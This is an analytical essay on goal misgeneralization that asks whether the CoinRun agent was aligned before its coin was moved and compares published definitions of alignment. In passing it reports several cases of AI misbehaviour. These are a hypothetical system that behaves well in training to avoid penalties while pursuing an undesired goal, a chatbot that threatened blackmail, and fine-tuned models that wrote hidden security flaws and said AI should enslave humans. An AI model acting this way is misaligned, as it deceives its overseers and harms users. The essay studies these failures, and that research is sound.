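# Was a Goal-Misgeneralizing AI Agent Ever Aligned? Judging Its Behavior Before the Distribution Shift

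## The CoinRun agent and the verdicts on its past

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what people want, or at least try to. Goal misgeneralization is one way that effort can fail. An agent, a program that acts step by step in some environment, learns a task well. When it then meets conditions unlike those of its training, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. Nobody sees the failure until the conditions change, which raises the question of whether the agent was aligned before then, when it did exactly what everyone wanted.

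The question is easier to handle with a small example than with a large one, and the standard small example is a video game.

### The experiment

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and picks up a coin. A program generates the levels, so there is no fixed set to memorize. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used the game for one of the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization.

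The CoinRun agent was a neural network. At each step it took in the picture on the screen and output an action. Its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, determined which picture led to which action. This rule from observations to actions is the agent's policy. The network played badly at first and was trained by reinforcement learning. It played level after level, receiving a number called the reward according to a scoring rule, and an algorithm adjusted the weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. Touching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the level, and everything else gave 0.

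An agent's training distribution is the set of situations it meets in training and how often it meets each one. This agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. The levels varied a good deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets later. Langosco and colleagues created one by placing the coin at a random reachable spot in the test levels. The agent had never trained on such levels.

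The agent still played skillfully, avoiding enemies and obstacles as it ran to the right-hand end of the level, but it often went straight past the coin. It did collect some coins, but a player that could not see coins would also bump into a few. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to move right, whereas its designers wanted it to go to the coin. Moving right is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that calls for the same behavior as the intended goal throughout training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got the same result with a different training algorithm and a network with memory.

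The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which is what the designers wanted to encourage. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the reward could not favor going to the coin over going to the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the shift in terms of distinguishing levels, where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy goal lead to different behavior. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training, which was zero in the basic CoinRun experiment, and rises to β after the shift. The risk of misgeneralization is greatest when α is close to zero, and the failure matters most when β is close to one.

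### Why this is not a loss of skill

Agents can also fail more simply after a shift, by no longer doing anything sensible. Most earlier research on the subject dealt with failures of this kind. Langosco and colleagues illustrate one in the slides for their conference talk by changing the contrast of the CoinRun agent's visual input. An agent that dies or gets stuck because the screen looks strange has lost a capability but given no sign of pursuing a different goal.

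One agent can fail in both ways. Shah and colleagues describe a three-dimensional game in which the agent must visit colored spheres in the right order. In training, a scripted bot often visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left the view alone and swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot competently and collected one penalty after another. Standing still or acting at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, far more than the agent earned by following the bot. Safety researchers worry more about misdirected skill than about lost skill mainly because a capable agent can, as Langosco and colleagues point out, steer its way into arbitrarily bad situations, whereas a clumsy one causes accidents.

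It is not always clear whether a system has learned the wrong goal or just failed at the right one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes an image classifier that learned to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. It does badly at spotting cancer in more varied photographs. One could describe it as a competent ruler detector with the wrong goal, or as a cancer detector that doesn't work. CoinRun is a better case to reason from because the agent visibly keeps its skill and gets through the whole level.

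A low score alone doesn't show which kind of failure occurred, or even that the agent is at fault. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that a bad outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment. It adds that intentions are easy to reconstruct afterward, so a system should be judged against a target fixed beforehand. CoinRun meets this condition, since the reward was for the coin from the start.

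In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the intended goal was less clear. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which the red line blocked its way to the gem. The researchers note that this is a failure only if the designers cared about shape and not color.

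### The same weights before and after

The CoinRun agent is hard to judge because nothing in it changed between training and testing. The test involved no further training, so the weights were the same on the last training level and the first test level. The network in this experiment also had no memory. Each action depended only on the current picture, so the agent could not have registered that it had left its training levels. Apart from chance, it performed worse in the test only because the coin was in a different place.

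If a courier delivers parcels faithfully for a year and then starts driving past the addresses, he has presumably changed his mind or had a hidden purpose from the beginning, and we could try to find out which. The CoinRun agent's history contains no such event, yet its behavior went from excellent to poor, measured by what the designers wanted. There are four possible verdicts on its past, all consistent with these facts.

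The retrospective verdict is that the agent was misaligned all along, because it was always an agent that runs to the right and moving the coin only revealed this. Much of the literature leans this way, at least in its wording. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which also uses the coin example, describes a learned goal that "appears correct during training" but later turns out to be wrong. A goal that only appeared correct was presumably never correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) more explicitly treats the sources of misalignment as properties of the AI system itself, not of the setting in which people use it. If that is right, an unchanged system cannot have gone from aligned to misaligned. But the same passage says that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment "for specific inputs", so the verdict can still depend on the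 situations the agent faces.

On the time-indexed verdict, the agent was aligned while the coin was at the right-hand end of the level and became misaligned when somebody moved the coin. This is close to how people talk about a tool that worked until last week. Oddly, it implies that an agent can become misaligned even though nothing about it has changed.

The distribution-indexed verdict avoids the oddity by leaving out dates. Under this verdict, the agent is aligned on levels where the coin is at the right-hand end and misaligned on levels where the coin is elsewhere, and both were already true during training. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is close to this view, describing a system that "correctly follows an objective in its training environment" but applies it in unintended ways in a different environment.

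The time-indexed and distribution-indexed verdicts are easy to confuse, but they would differ if the researchers had put the coins back the next day. The agent would have become aligned again on the time-indexed verdict, while the distribution-indexed verdict would not have changed, because the full description already covered both kinds of level.

The last verdict, indeterminacy, is that nothing about the agent before the shift settled whether its goal was the coin or the right-hand end, so the question of whether it was aligned then has no answer. Part of the case for this view comes from Shah and colleagues, who count a goal as consistent with an agent's behavior if the behavior can be seen as achieving it, and who note that several goals may meet this test. In CoinRun training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" both meet it, as does "go to the tall wall", a rival that Langosco and colleagues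 consider.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* remarks that observers see only a system's behavior and therefore cannot know what goal it has learned, if any. This claim is weaker than the indeterminacy verdict and does not establish it, because an agent can have a goal that observers cannot identify. A defense of that verdict must also account for the weights, which already determined what the agent would do if someone moved the coin. So before anyone tested the agent, there was a fact about its dispositions, its standing tendencies to act in certain ways under certain conditions. Whether such a fact amounts to having a goal remains open.

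### Two meanings of "aligned"

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Under a behavioral definition, whether a system is aligned depends on what it does or would do. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three conceptions of alignment in current research, and under one of them an AI is aligned if it "does that which we want it to do". Under a motivational definition, alignment depends on what the system is trying to do. The best-known example is from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), who writes in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano's definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes its employer likes them is still aligned.

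Whether the CoinRun agent was aligned during training depends on the definition of alignment. Under a behavioral definition based only on what the agent did, it was aligned. If the definition also covers what the agent would have done had the coin been elsewhere, its training record is not enough to show that it was aligned. The record is also insufficient under a motivational definition, because an agent can reach the coin every time without trying to.

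The definitions also treat lost skill differently. Jha and colleagues' behavioral conception counts any output that is less than fully competent as misaligned, so an agent that performs worse after a change of contrast would be misaligned too. Christiano would attribute that failure to a lack of ability.

The motivational definition may not apply to the CoinRun agent. The agent works from images of a game and has no evident concept of an operator whose wishes it might try to meet. Christiano allows that when an assistant cannot recognize or communicate with its operator, it may make no sense to ask whether the two are aligned. People who call the agent misaligned in the motivational sense usually mean, more loosely, that it was pursuing the end of the level rather than the coin.

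Official documents don't keep to one meaning either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) first explains "misaligned" as having goals that conflict with people's intentions, and a few pages later as having a propensity for behavior that conflicts with those intentions. It then uses the coin experiment as an example of how misalignment arises, saying that the model generalizes incorrectly from its training data. On this account, the problem began in training, well before the coin was moved.

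### What the training record was worth

Someone deciding whether to approve the agent before the coin moved would have seen a very good record. Testing the agent on new levels, the usual precaution, would not have changed that, because the same generator would have put the coin at the right-hand end of each one.

Whether the approval was correct depends on which claim was being certified. The claim that the agent goes after coins wherever they are was already false when the approval was signed. The claim that the agent reaches the coin when it is at the right-hand end was true and still is, but it was too narrow to help anyone who wanted to use the agent on other levels.

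In a video game neither mistake does much harm. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes two hypothetical systems that are far more capable. One does what its designers intend. The other pursues some undesired goal but behaves well in training because it can tell that it would be penalized for behaving badly. Their training records are the same. The retrospective verdict on the second system is hard to reject, since by assumption it had the undesired goal all along.

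Nobody can assume the answer for a real agent, and the verdict affects what to do after a failure. If the approval was false from the start, every other agent approved on the same kind of record is in doubt, including those that have not yet failed. If the approval was true but too narrow, those agents can stay in use as long as someone can make sure that the coin, or its equivalent, stays where it was in training.

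## What behavioral definitions say about the time before the shift

Applying a behavioral definition of alignment requires a standard of acceptable behavior and a range of situations in which the system has to meet it. The range matters for the CoinRun agent because the agent does well or badly depending on where the coin is. Researchers tend to state the standard carefully but are less careful about the range, which some well-known definitions omit.

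Several of the definitions below are of goal misgeneralization, not alignment. They tell us whether an agent was aligned only if we also assume that an agent is aligned wherever its behavior serves the intended goal.

### Goals that fit the behavior in one setting

Shah and colleagues test whether behavior is "consistent with a goal" in one setting at a time, such as the training levels or the test levels. In practice, a goal passes if the model does the task well in that setting without further tuning. A training goal or test goal is one that fits the behavior in that setting. The test draws partly on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining a system's behavior by treating the system as if it had beliefs and aims. The model does not have to represent the goal internally or want anything.

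In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go to the end" are both training goals, but only "go to the end" is a test goal. All the main examples in the paper follow this pattern. If being aligned in a setting means that the intended goal fits the behavior there, then the agent was aligned on the training levels and misaligned on the test levels. This is the distribution-indexed verdict. The definition doesn't determine which of the two goals the agent really had in training, because it never singles out one goal as the agent's own.

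To exclude cases of lost skill, the definition also requires that the model be capable of the intended goal in the test setting. A model counts as capable if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Shah and colleagues call this provisional. The CoinRun agent very likely meets the condition, since it can already run and jump and would only have to learn what to head for. Because the condition depends on what a slightly different set of weights would do, even this definition does not rest purely on observed behavior.

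"Does the task well" is also a matter of degree, as another of their games shows. The agent collects apples, avoids monsters, and can pick up shields that destroy any monster that runs into it. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around, so shields were nearly always worth having. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The training data contained enough information to tell the goal of collecting apples from the goal of collecting shields, because the agent got rewards for apples and never for shields. Both still count as training goals, because an agent pursuing either would have scored well. The agent's behavior in the test fell between the two, with fewer shields than a pure shield collector would have gathered and more than an agent trained on long episodes did.

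A third game has no fixed training setting. The agent learns continuously while it chops down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as its training data. Early on, the agent was too clumsy to threaten the forest, so it needed the same improvements whether the goal was to chop sustainably or as fast as possible. Then it became good enough to clear most of its environments completely, and it took a long time to learn restraint. Because the training data grow with every step, anyone who says this agent was "aligned in training" has to specify the time as well as the setting.

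### Definitions that apply only after the shift

The formal definition in Langosco and colleagues compares two explanations of a trajectory, the record of what a policy did in one run. The first is that the trajectory came from an agent pursuing some reward function, and the second is that it came from a "device", a rule that produces actions without aiming at anything. The score for the agent explanation is the probability that an agent would produce the trajectory, averaged over the possible reward functions and weighted by each function's prior probability. The device explanation is scored the same way, over possible rules. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns a low reward in the test environment and its test trajectories are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

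This definition applies only to test trajectories. An agent that runs competently past the coin satisfies it whatever was true of the agent earlier, so the definition doesn't settle whether the agent was aligned during training. The less formal definition in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also covers only behavior after the shift. It requires that the policy's behavior "on the new distribution" competently advance a high-level goal other than the intended one.

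One can still run the calculation on training behavior, and Langosco and colleagues did so in a small grid world where the task was to reach a goal square. They report negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation. A trajectory from the training maze scored 5.7 as an agent's behavior and 20.8 as a device's. When the goal had moved and the policy went to the old spot, the scores were 14.1 and 30, respectively. In both cases, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that the policy was an agent. A policy that had only memorized its route, and got stuck when it started from a new square, scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, which gave a probability of about 7% that it was an agent.

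So the method can detect that a policy was after something in training. Finding out what it was after takes another step, in which the probability of each candidate goal follows from Bayes' rule:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

Here R is a candidate reward function and τ is the observed trajectory. On a CoinRun level with the coin at the right-hand end, an agent seeking the coin and an agent seeking the end would behave alike, so P(τ | R) is the same for both goals and their prior odds don't change. An observer who began by thinking the two goals equally likely would still think so after watching all 100,000 training levels, whereas a single run straight past a coin would change the odds sharply. Before the shift, the odds between these goals depend entirely on the prior, and Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

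The agent's weights never changed, which may be a good argument for applying the answer from the test to training as well. But this argument is about the agent and is not part of the behavioral definition.

### Definitions that leave the range unstated

*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) calls an agent impact aligned if it takes no actions that people "would judge to be bad/problematic/dangerous/catastrophic". The present tense leaves open which actions count. The CoinRun agent was impact aligned in training if the definition covers only what it had done so far, but it was already misaligned if the definition covers what it was liable to do on any level. Some of the paper's other definitions do specify the situations they cover. For example, an agent is robust if it performs well on its training objective "even in deployment/off-distribution".

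Hubinger's definition of outer alignment asks whether an objective would lead to good behavior in a model that optimized it perfectly, given "infinite data". One commenter asked which distribution the data come from, and which distribution "off-distribution" is relative to. Hubinger replied that the standard covers every input the model ever actually receives, including in deployment. Hubinger added that covering every input it *could* encounter would be harder to define because it relies on a counterfactual.

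Applied to impact alignment, this answer has the strange consequence that the verdict on the training period depends on what somebody decides to do afterward. If the researchers had deleted the CoinRun agent at the end of training, it would never have encountered a level with the coin moved, so it would count as aligned. Since they did test it, it counts as misaligned, and because the range covers the agent's whole existence, it was misaligned during training too. Another reader objected that a model could meet a standard of this kind just by memorizing the right answers to the finite set of inputs it will ever get, which does not sound like alignment either.

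Changes in the agent's abilities raise the same difficulty as changes in its surroundings. One commenter imagined a robot that wants to beat its owner at chess. A weak robot only makes good chess moves, but a stronger robot with the same objective might work out how to drug the owner's tea. Whether the weak robot is aligned depends on whether the definition covers only the abilities and opportunities it will actually have, or any it might have.

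Hubinger also defines intent alignment, which requires first inferring a goal from the agent's behavior. The agent passes if a policy that pursued this goal, its "behavioral objective", as well as possible would be impact aligned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had introduced the behavioral objective as the objective a system appears to optimize, and proposed defining it more precisely as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a system's behavior.

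Nobody has said what would make inverse reinforcement learning "perfect," as the 2019 definition requires. One critic asked whether the definition assumes an agent that never makes mistakes, and how it chooses between reward functions that fit the training data equally well. A co-author accepted the criticism and agreed that the words "more formally" should not have introduced the definition. The candidate objectives also need some restriction. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap has the behavioral objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and an objective of that kind is uninformative because it fits any system.

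The tie is what makes the CoinRun agent hard to judge. The 2020 post suggests applying perfect inference "in the limit of infinite data", but infinite data from levels with the coin at the right-hand end would leave the tie in place. Data from every possible environment would break it. A commenter in a later discussion cited a proof that an experimenter who can vary the environment at will can recover an agent's reward function, apart from harmless changes such as rescaling. The proof assumes finite, fixed sets of states and actions and an agent that acts optimally. If the data covered every possible environment, the behavioral objective would be something like "go right", and the agent would have failed the test for intent alignment during training. The same definition therefore gives the retrospective verdict with that data, but no answer if the coin is always at the right-hand end.

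That later discussion took place under Abram Demski's *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021), which proposes changing the definition. Demski points out that a behavioral objective summarizes what a system actually accomplishes. This makes intent alignment a fact about the system's impact, and it is then unclear why anyone would separate it from impact alignment. He thinks Hubinger intended "behavioral" to imply that the objective stays the same in new situations, but the definition doesn't include this. He proposes basing intent alignment on the internal objective, the goal represented inside the agent that it uses to choose its actions. If the CoinRun agent's internal objective was "go to the end", it was misaligned in training regardless of the choice of levels.

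The repair only helps with agents that have an internal objective in the required sense. One commenter wanted a broader notion that covers messier goals, made up of competing internal representations and rules of thumb, because otherwise even humans might not count as acting intentionally. Another commenter took the internal objective to be what an agent would turn out to pursue across every possible environment, and the behavioral objective to be what it appears to pursue in the environments people have tried. On that reading, an agent may turn out not to care about a goal it seemed to have, and "never did". The same commenter later decided that the two definitions should be swapped, so "behavioral" can evidently suggest either range of environments.

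### Agreement across distributions

The 2019 paper defines two terms that do refer to more than one range. The terms apply to trained models that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model robustly aligned if its internal objective and the training objective "robustly agree" across distributions, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree "on past training data" but not robustly across possible future data from testing, deployment or further training.

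"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, a reward for reaching anything red would be equivalent. The agent is then put in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. It is robustly aligned if it reliably goes to the blue doors, and pseudo-aligned if it reliably goes to the red objects.

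Since both terms cover possible future data, either can apply to an agent before anyone builds a maze with blue doors. The paper's wording supports two answers to whether a pseudo-aligned agent is misaligned in training. The main text describes the two objectives as agreeing on the training data, which is real agreement over a limited range and suggests the distribution-indexed verdict. The glossary describes a pseudo-aligned model as one that "appears aligned on the training data", and if the alignment was only apparent, the agent was misaligned all along.

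Strictly, neither term applies to the CoinRun agent unless it is an optimizer, and Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate that it is. The terms are also not purely behavioral, because Hubinger and colleagues insist that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its inputs and outputs. People who call the CoinRun agent pseudo-aligned keep the term's comparison of behavior across distributions but drop its requirement that the agent be an optimizer.

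Researchers use the term "inner alignment" in two senses. Some say it fails when "your capabilities generalize but your objective does not". Others use it to mean closing the gap between the training objective and a model's internal objective. In the 2020 post, Hubinger noted the confusion, reserved the term for closing the gap, and called the broader property objective robustness. For the CoinRun agent, such a gap would already exist during training, but its objective could fail to generalize only once the agent faced a new distribution.

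*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) is the most explicit about which distributions its definition covers. Its theorems on training AI systems to report what they know require an exact definition. Under that definition, an agent misgeneralizes if its policy is optimal for the training objective on every training distribution, but is optimal for some other objective and very far from optimal for the training one on the new distributions.

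This definition includes both ranges, and none of the others comes closer to the distribution-indexed verdict. The CoinRun agent served the intended goal on one range and a different goal on the other. Friedl and colleagues also define an agent as a function that assigns a policy to every possible distribution, so what it would do with the coin on other distributions is part of the agent from the beginning. A network with fixed weights, like the one in CoinRun, has the same policy on every distribution. Real experiments cannot meet the requirement of an optimal policy, because trained agents sometimes die or get stuck.

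Friedl and colleagues separately define ambiguity as a property of training environments. An environment is ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. CoinRun training with the coin at the right-hand end roughly fits this definition. An agent trained in an ambiguous environment may still have a definite goal, so this kind of ambiguity does not establish that the agent's goal is indeterminate. In their example, a model learns from an engineer's accurate labels to judge whether computer code is correct. It could learn to predict correctness or to predict what the engineer would say, and these differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The training does not determine which of the two the model will learn, but the trained model may still have learned one of them.

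### Propensities, outputs and motives

Definitions for policymakers are looser. In the glossary of the 2026 international report, Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's propensity "to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values, or norms". A propensity is a kind of disposition, and a system can have one without ever showing it. When they discuss how people might lose control of AI, they also list harmful propensity separately from the deployment environment. By that division, moving the coin changed the environment but not the agent's propensity, which points to the retrospective verdict.

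The definition is not quite enough to call the agent misaligned before the shift. The agent's propensity was to run to the right, which matched everyone's intentions on the training levels. Calling the propensity itself misaligned requires considering other levels, which the definition does not include.

Elsewhere in the same report, Bengio and colleagues judge a system by its actual outputs. They call an early version of one leading chatbot, which threatened a user with blackmail, misaligned "in the sense that it produced outputs no one intended". By this usage, the CoinRun agent was aligned until it first ran past a coin, which is the time-indexed verdict. The glossary places the failure earlier, in training. It defines goal misgeneralization as "a training failure" in which a system learns a goal consistent with its training data but generalizes incorrectly to new data. The report could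 therefore be cited for three of the four verdicts.

Christiano's motivational definition doesn't require specifying a range of situations, because it treats behavior only as evidence of what the agent is trying to do. If trying depends on what is inside the agent, and the inside of the CoinRun agent did not change, then the answer should be the same on the last training level and the first test level. The time-indexed verdict is therefore hard to defend under a motivational definition, unless what an agent is trying to do can itself depend on its surroundings. This doesn't settle which answer is right. Christiano warns against assuming that a system is trying to get whatever its training rewarded. Natural selection favored humans who reproduced, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to have as many descendants as possible. Similarly, the reward for coins does not show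 that the agent was ever trying to get coins. Christiano also admits that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system.

### Where the wording goes beyond the definitions

Researchers often describe an agent's past more confidently than their definitions allow. Langosco and colleagues do this in two conflicting descriptions of their CoinRun agent. In a figure caption, they write that the agent's skill generalizes "but its goal of collecting coins does not", which implies that it had that goal in training. Later they conclude that the agent learned to "move right" rather than to move to the coin, so it never had the goal of collecting coins.

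The caption could be read charitably in two ways. Langosco and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "goal" they mean goal-directed behavior, and the agent did show coin-collecting behavior in training that did not carry over. Or "its goal" may just mean the goal the designers had set. The caption is defensible on either reading, but it then no longer describes what the agent was pursuing. Langosco and colleagues are more careful when they introduce the experiments, where they allow that other objectives might also explain the behavior and say that it is enough to show that a plausible proxy exists.

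Friedl and colleagues write that an agent "might pursue a new goal off-distribution", which suggests that it replaces one goal with another. A few paragraphs earlier, they describe an agent that internalizes a goal that matches the training objective only in training. That agent has the same goal throughout. Their formal definition fits both descriptions. Shah and colleagues also write in their abstract of a program that pursues an undesired goal "that leads to good performance in training situations", although by their own definition the intended goal fits the program's behavior in those situations just as well.

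*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives a purely behavioral definition under a heading about internally represented goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that the coin agent "in fact learns" to go to the end of the level, but the agent's behavior in training is not enough to support this claim about what training produced. In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* more cautiously judged that nobody could yet show conclusively that the systems in such examples had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

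The experiments are no less informative for this, but a caption or an abstract is not a reliable basis for judging whether the agent was aligned before the shift.

### Whether the range settles the verdict

The table applies each definition to the CoinRun agent as it was at the end of training. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, and most of the researchers never stated a verdict themselves.

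| Definition | Situations it covers | Verdict on the agent in training |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues: behavior consistent with a goal | One setting at a time | Aligned on the training levels; no answer on which goal it really had |
| Langosco and colleagues: goal misgeneralization | Test trajectories only | None |
| Hubinger: impact alignment | Not stated | Aligned if only past actions count; misaligned if possible ones do |
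| Hubinger: intent alignment | Whatever data the inference uses | Undecided on training levels; misaligned if the data come from all levels |
| Hubinger and colleagues: pseudo-alignment | Past training data and possible future data | Pseudo-aligned, provided it has an internal objective |
| Friedl and colleagues: goal misgeneralization | Training and new distributions, separately | Serves the intended goal on the first and another goal on the second |
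| Bengio and colleagues: propensity | Not stated | Misaligned if levels with a moved coin count |
| Bengio and colleagues: unintended outputs | Actual outputs | Aligned |
| Christiano: what the agent is trying to do | None; it concerns motives | Behavior does not settle it, and the definition may not apply |

The table suggests that calling a definition "behavioral" does not settle whether the agent was aligned, because the verdict depends on which situations the definition covers. Suppose the standard is always that the agent nearly always touches the coin, and only the range of levels changes. The agent passes on the levels it played in training and on new levels from the same generator, but it fails on levels where the coin can be in any reachable place. All three results are about the same weights, and all three were true before anyone moved a coin.

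A behavioral definition that covers what the agent *would* do still has to specify which levels count, because the agent would do different things on different levels. People who use such a definition to conclude that the agent was already misaligned before the shift have usually counted levels where the coin was moved, without saying so.

Changing the standard can also reverse a verdict, even when the range of situations stays fixed. Hubinger's list for impact alignment runs from "bad" to "catastrophic", and running past a coin in a video game is bad play but not catastrophic. If only catastrophic actions count against the agent, it was impact aligned on every level it ever saw, including those where it ignored the coin. But only a difference in the situations can explain how one agent passes before the shift and fails after it.

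Whether an agent counts as aligned also depends on how much of the range has to go well. Suppose the coin had been out of place in 2% of the training levels, and an agent had ignored coins. It would still have collected the coin in at least 98% of the levels it survived. Its average would be excellent, but it would be misaligned on its own training distribution under a rule that allows no failures. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents with 2% of the coins placed at random, most of the problem went away, so training would probably not have produced such an agent in this game. If another system did learn to ignore the rare cases, its failures would be hard to see from a good average.

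One reader of Hubinger's post pointed to the no-free-lunch theorems, results in learning theory which imply that no agent can do very well outside its training distribution unless something limits the situations it may meet there. A behavioral definition that counts every conceivable situation therefore makes every agent misaligned, before the shift as well as after it, and can't be used to distinguish between agents. If only the training levels count, almost any agent that finished its training successfully is aligned, and calling it aligned adds nothing to its training score. A useful range lies between these two and consists of the situations where people actually mean to use the agent. Somebody has to write those down, because they can't be learned from the agent's behavior.

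## Establishing what changed: the agent, its inputs or the world

Even when someone has specified which situations count, an agent may behave well in March and badly in June, and people will say that it became misaligned. Sometimes this is literally true because the agent changed and now behaves badly in situations it used to handle well. In other cases only its situation has changed, and "it became misaligned" is shorthand.

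One way to tell these cases apart is to stop further learning, restore the old situation, and see whether the old behavior returns. If it does, the change was probably in the situation; otherwise, the agent has changed. Many agents act partly at random, so the comparison needs many runs.

An agent's situation includes both its inputs and the world that its actions affect. These usually change together, but Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant in a case where only the world changes. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the assistant learns to schedule Alice's social life, and Alice likes to meet friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, Alice makes her request in the same words, and the assistant proposes the same restaurant, which she no longer wants. Any policy with fixed weights will respond as it did before, apart from random variation, if the world changes but its inputs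 do not.

### A fixed policy on alternating levels

Suppose researchers play the trained CoinRun agent on 100 levels, alternating between levels with the coin at the right-hand end and levels where the agent runs past a coin placed elsewhere. On the time-indexed verdict, the agent is aligned on the first level, misaligned on the second and aligned again on the third. Its alignment changes 99 times, although nothing in the agent does. The distribution-indexed verdict is that the agent is aligned on the first kind of level and misaligned on the second, which remains true throughout.

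The difficulty gets worse if two copies of the agent run side by side, each on a different kind of level. The same policy then serves the intended goal on one screen but not on the other, so whether it is aligned at that moment depends on which screen is meant.

A defender of the time-indexed verdict can reply that alignment could be a relation between an agent and its current surroundings. It could then change without any change inside the agent, just as a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child. This view is coherent, but it makes the date redundant, because we can tell whether the agent counts as aligned from where the coin is, and not from the date alone.

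Dates are still convenient when the world changes once and stays changed. "Alice's assistant has been misaligned since March 2020" would predict the assistant's behavior well for as long as the pandemic lasted. But it would also lead an engineer to look for a nonexistent software fault from that month.

It makes no difference if the agent causes the shift itself. In Shah and colleagues' monster game, the agent trained on short episodes caused the shift by destroying the monsters, but its policy was fixed. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had already experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

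### An agent that learns while it acts

In Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping game, the agent changes the forest while its experience in the forest changes the agent. The researchers ran the agent in 256 copies of the game at once and marked four points in its history:

- At point A, the agent acts at random and rarely chops anything. Most copies of the game have ten trees.
- Reward reaches its first peak just before point B, when the agent has learned to chop. But it goes for trees even when only one to three are left. It clears most copies completely, and a long period of almost no reward follows.
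- At point C, the agent has learned to leave the last one to three trees alone. The trees recover, and so does the reward.
- At point D, it holds back when six or fewer trees remain and chops readily when there are seven or more. Most copies now have six to nine trees.

To separate changes in the agent from changes in the forest, Shah and colleagues fixed the number of trees and measured how strongly the agent tended to chop them at different points in its training. On their scale, random actions would score roughly 0 and a greedy chopper roughly 1. With two trees left, the policy at A has little tendency to chop them, the policy at B tends to chop them, and the policy at D leaves them alone. The agent's behavior in the same situation therefore got worse and later improved, so "it became misaligned" is literally true here, at least under a behavioral definition.

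It is harder to say when the agent's goal went wrong. At point A it spared the trees because it hadn't learned to chop them, so sparing them is little evidence of good aims. Until the first peak in reward, its behavior fitted the sustainable goal and the greedy one equally well. We can tell from the measurements when greedy behavior appeared, but not whether a sustainable goal came before it.

The damage was reversible only because a cleared forest slowly grew back. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover. An agent whose learning causes a distribution shift may therefore also destroy the conditions it needs to recover from that shift.

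Unlike with the CoinRun agent, a date adds information for an agent like this because it identifies a version of the policy, such as "the policy at point B, with three or fewer trees left."

### Further training

Developers often fine-tune a finished large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, by training it further on a narrower task. This changes the model's weights. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) documents a case in which fine-tuning changed far more than anyone intended.

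Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. On a set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were also misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after similar fine-tuning. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

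Asking the same questions before and after training restores the old situation, but the old behavior doesn't return. The researchers could also locate when the change happened during training. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on either secure or insecure code and tested it every ten training steps. The two groups diverged after about 40 steps. Models training on insecure code kept increasing the probability they assigned to misaligned answers, while the others leveled off or improved.

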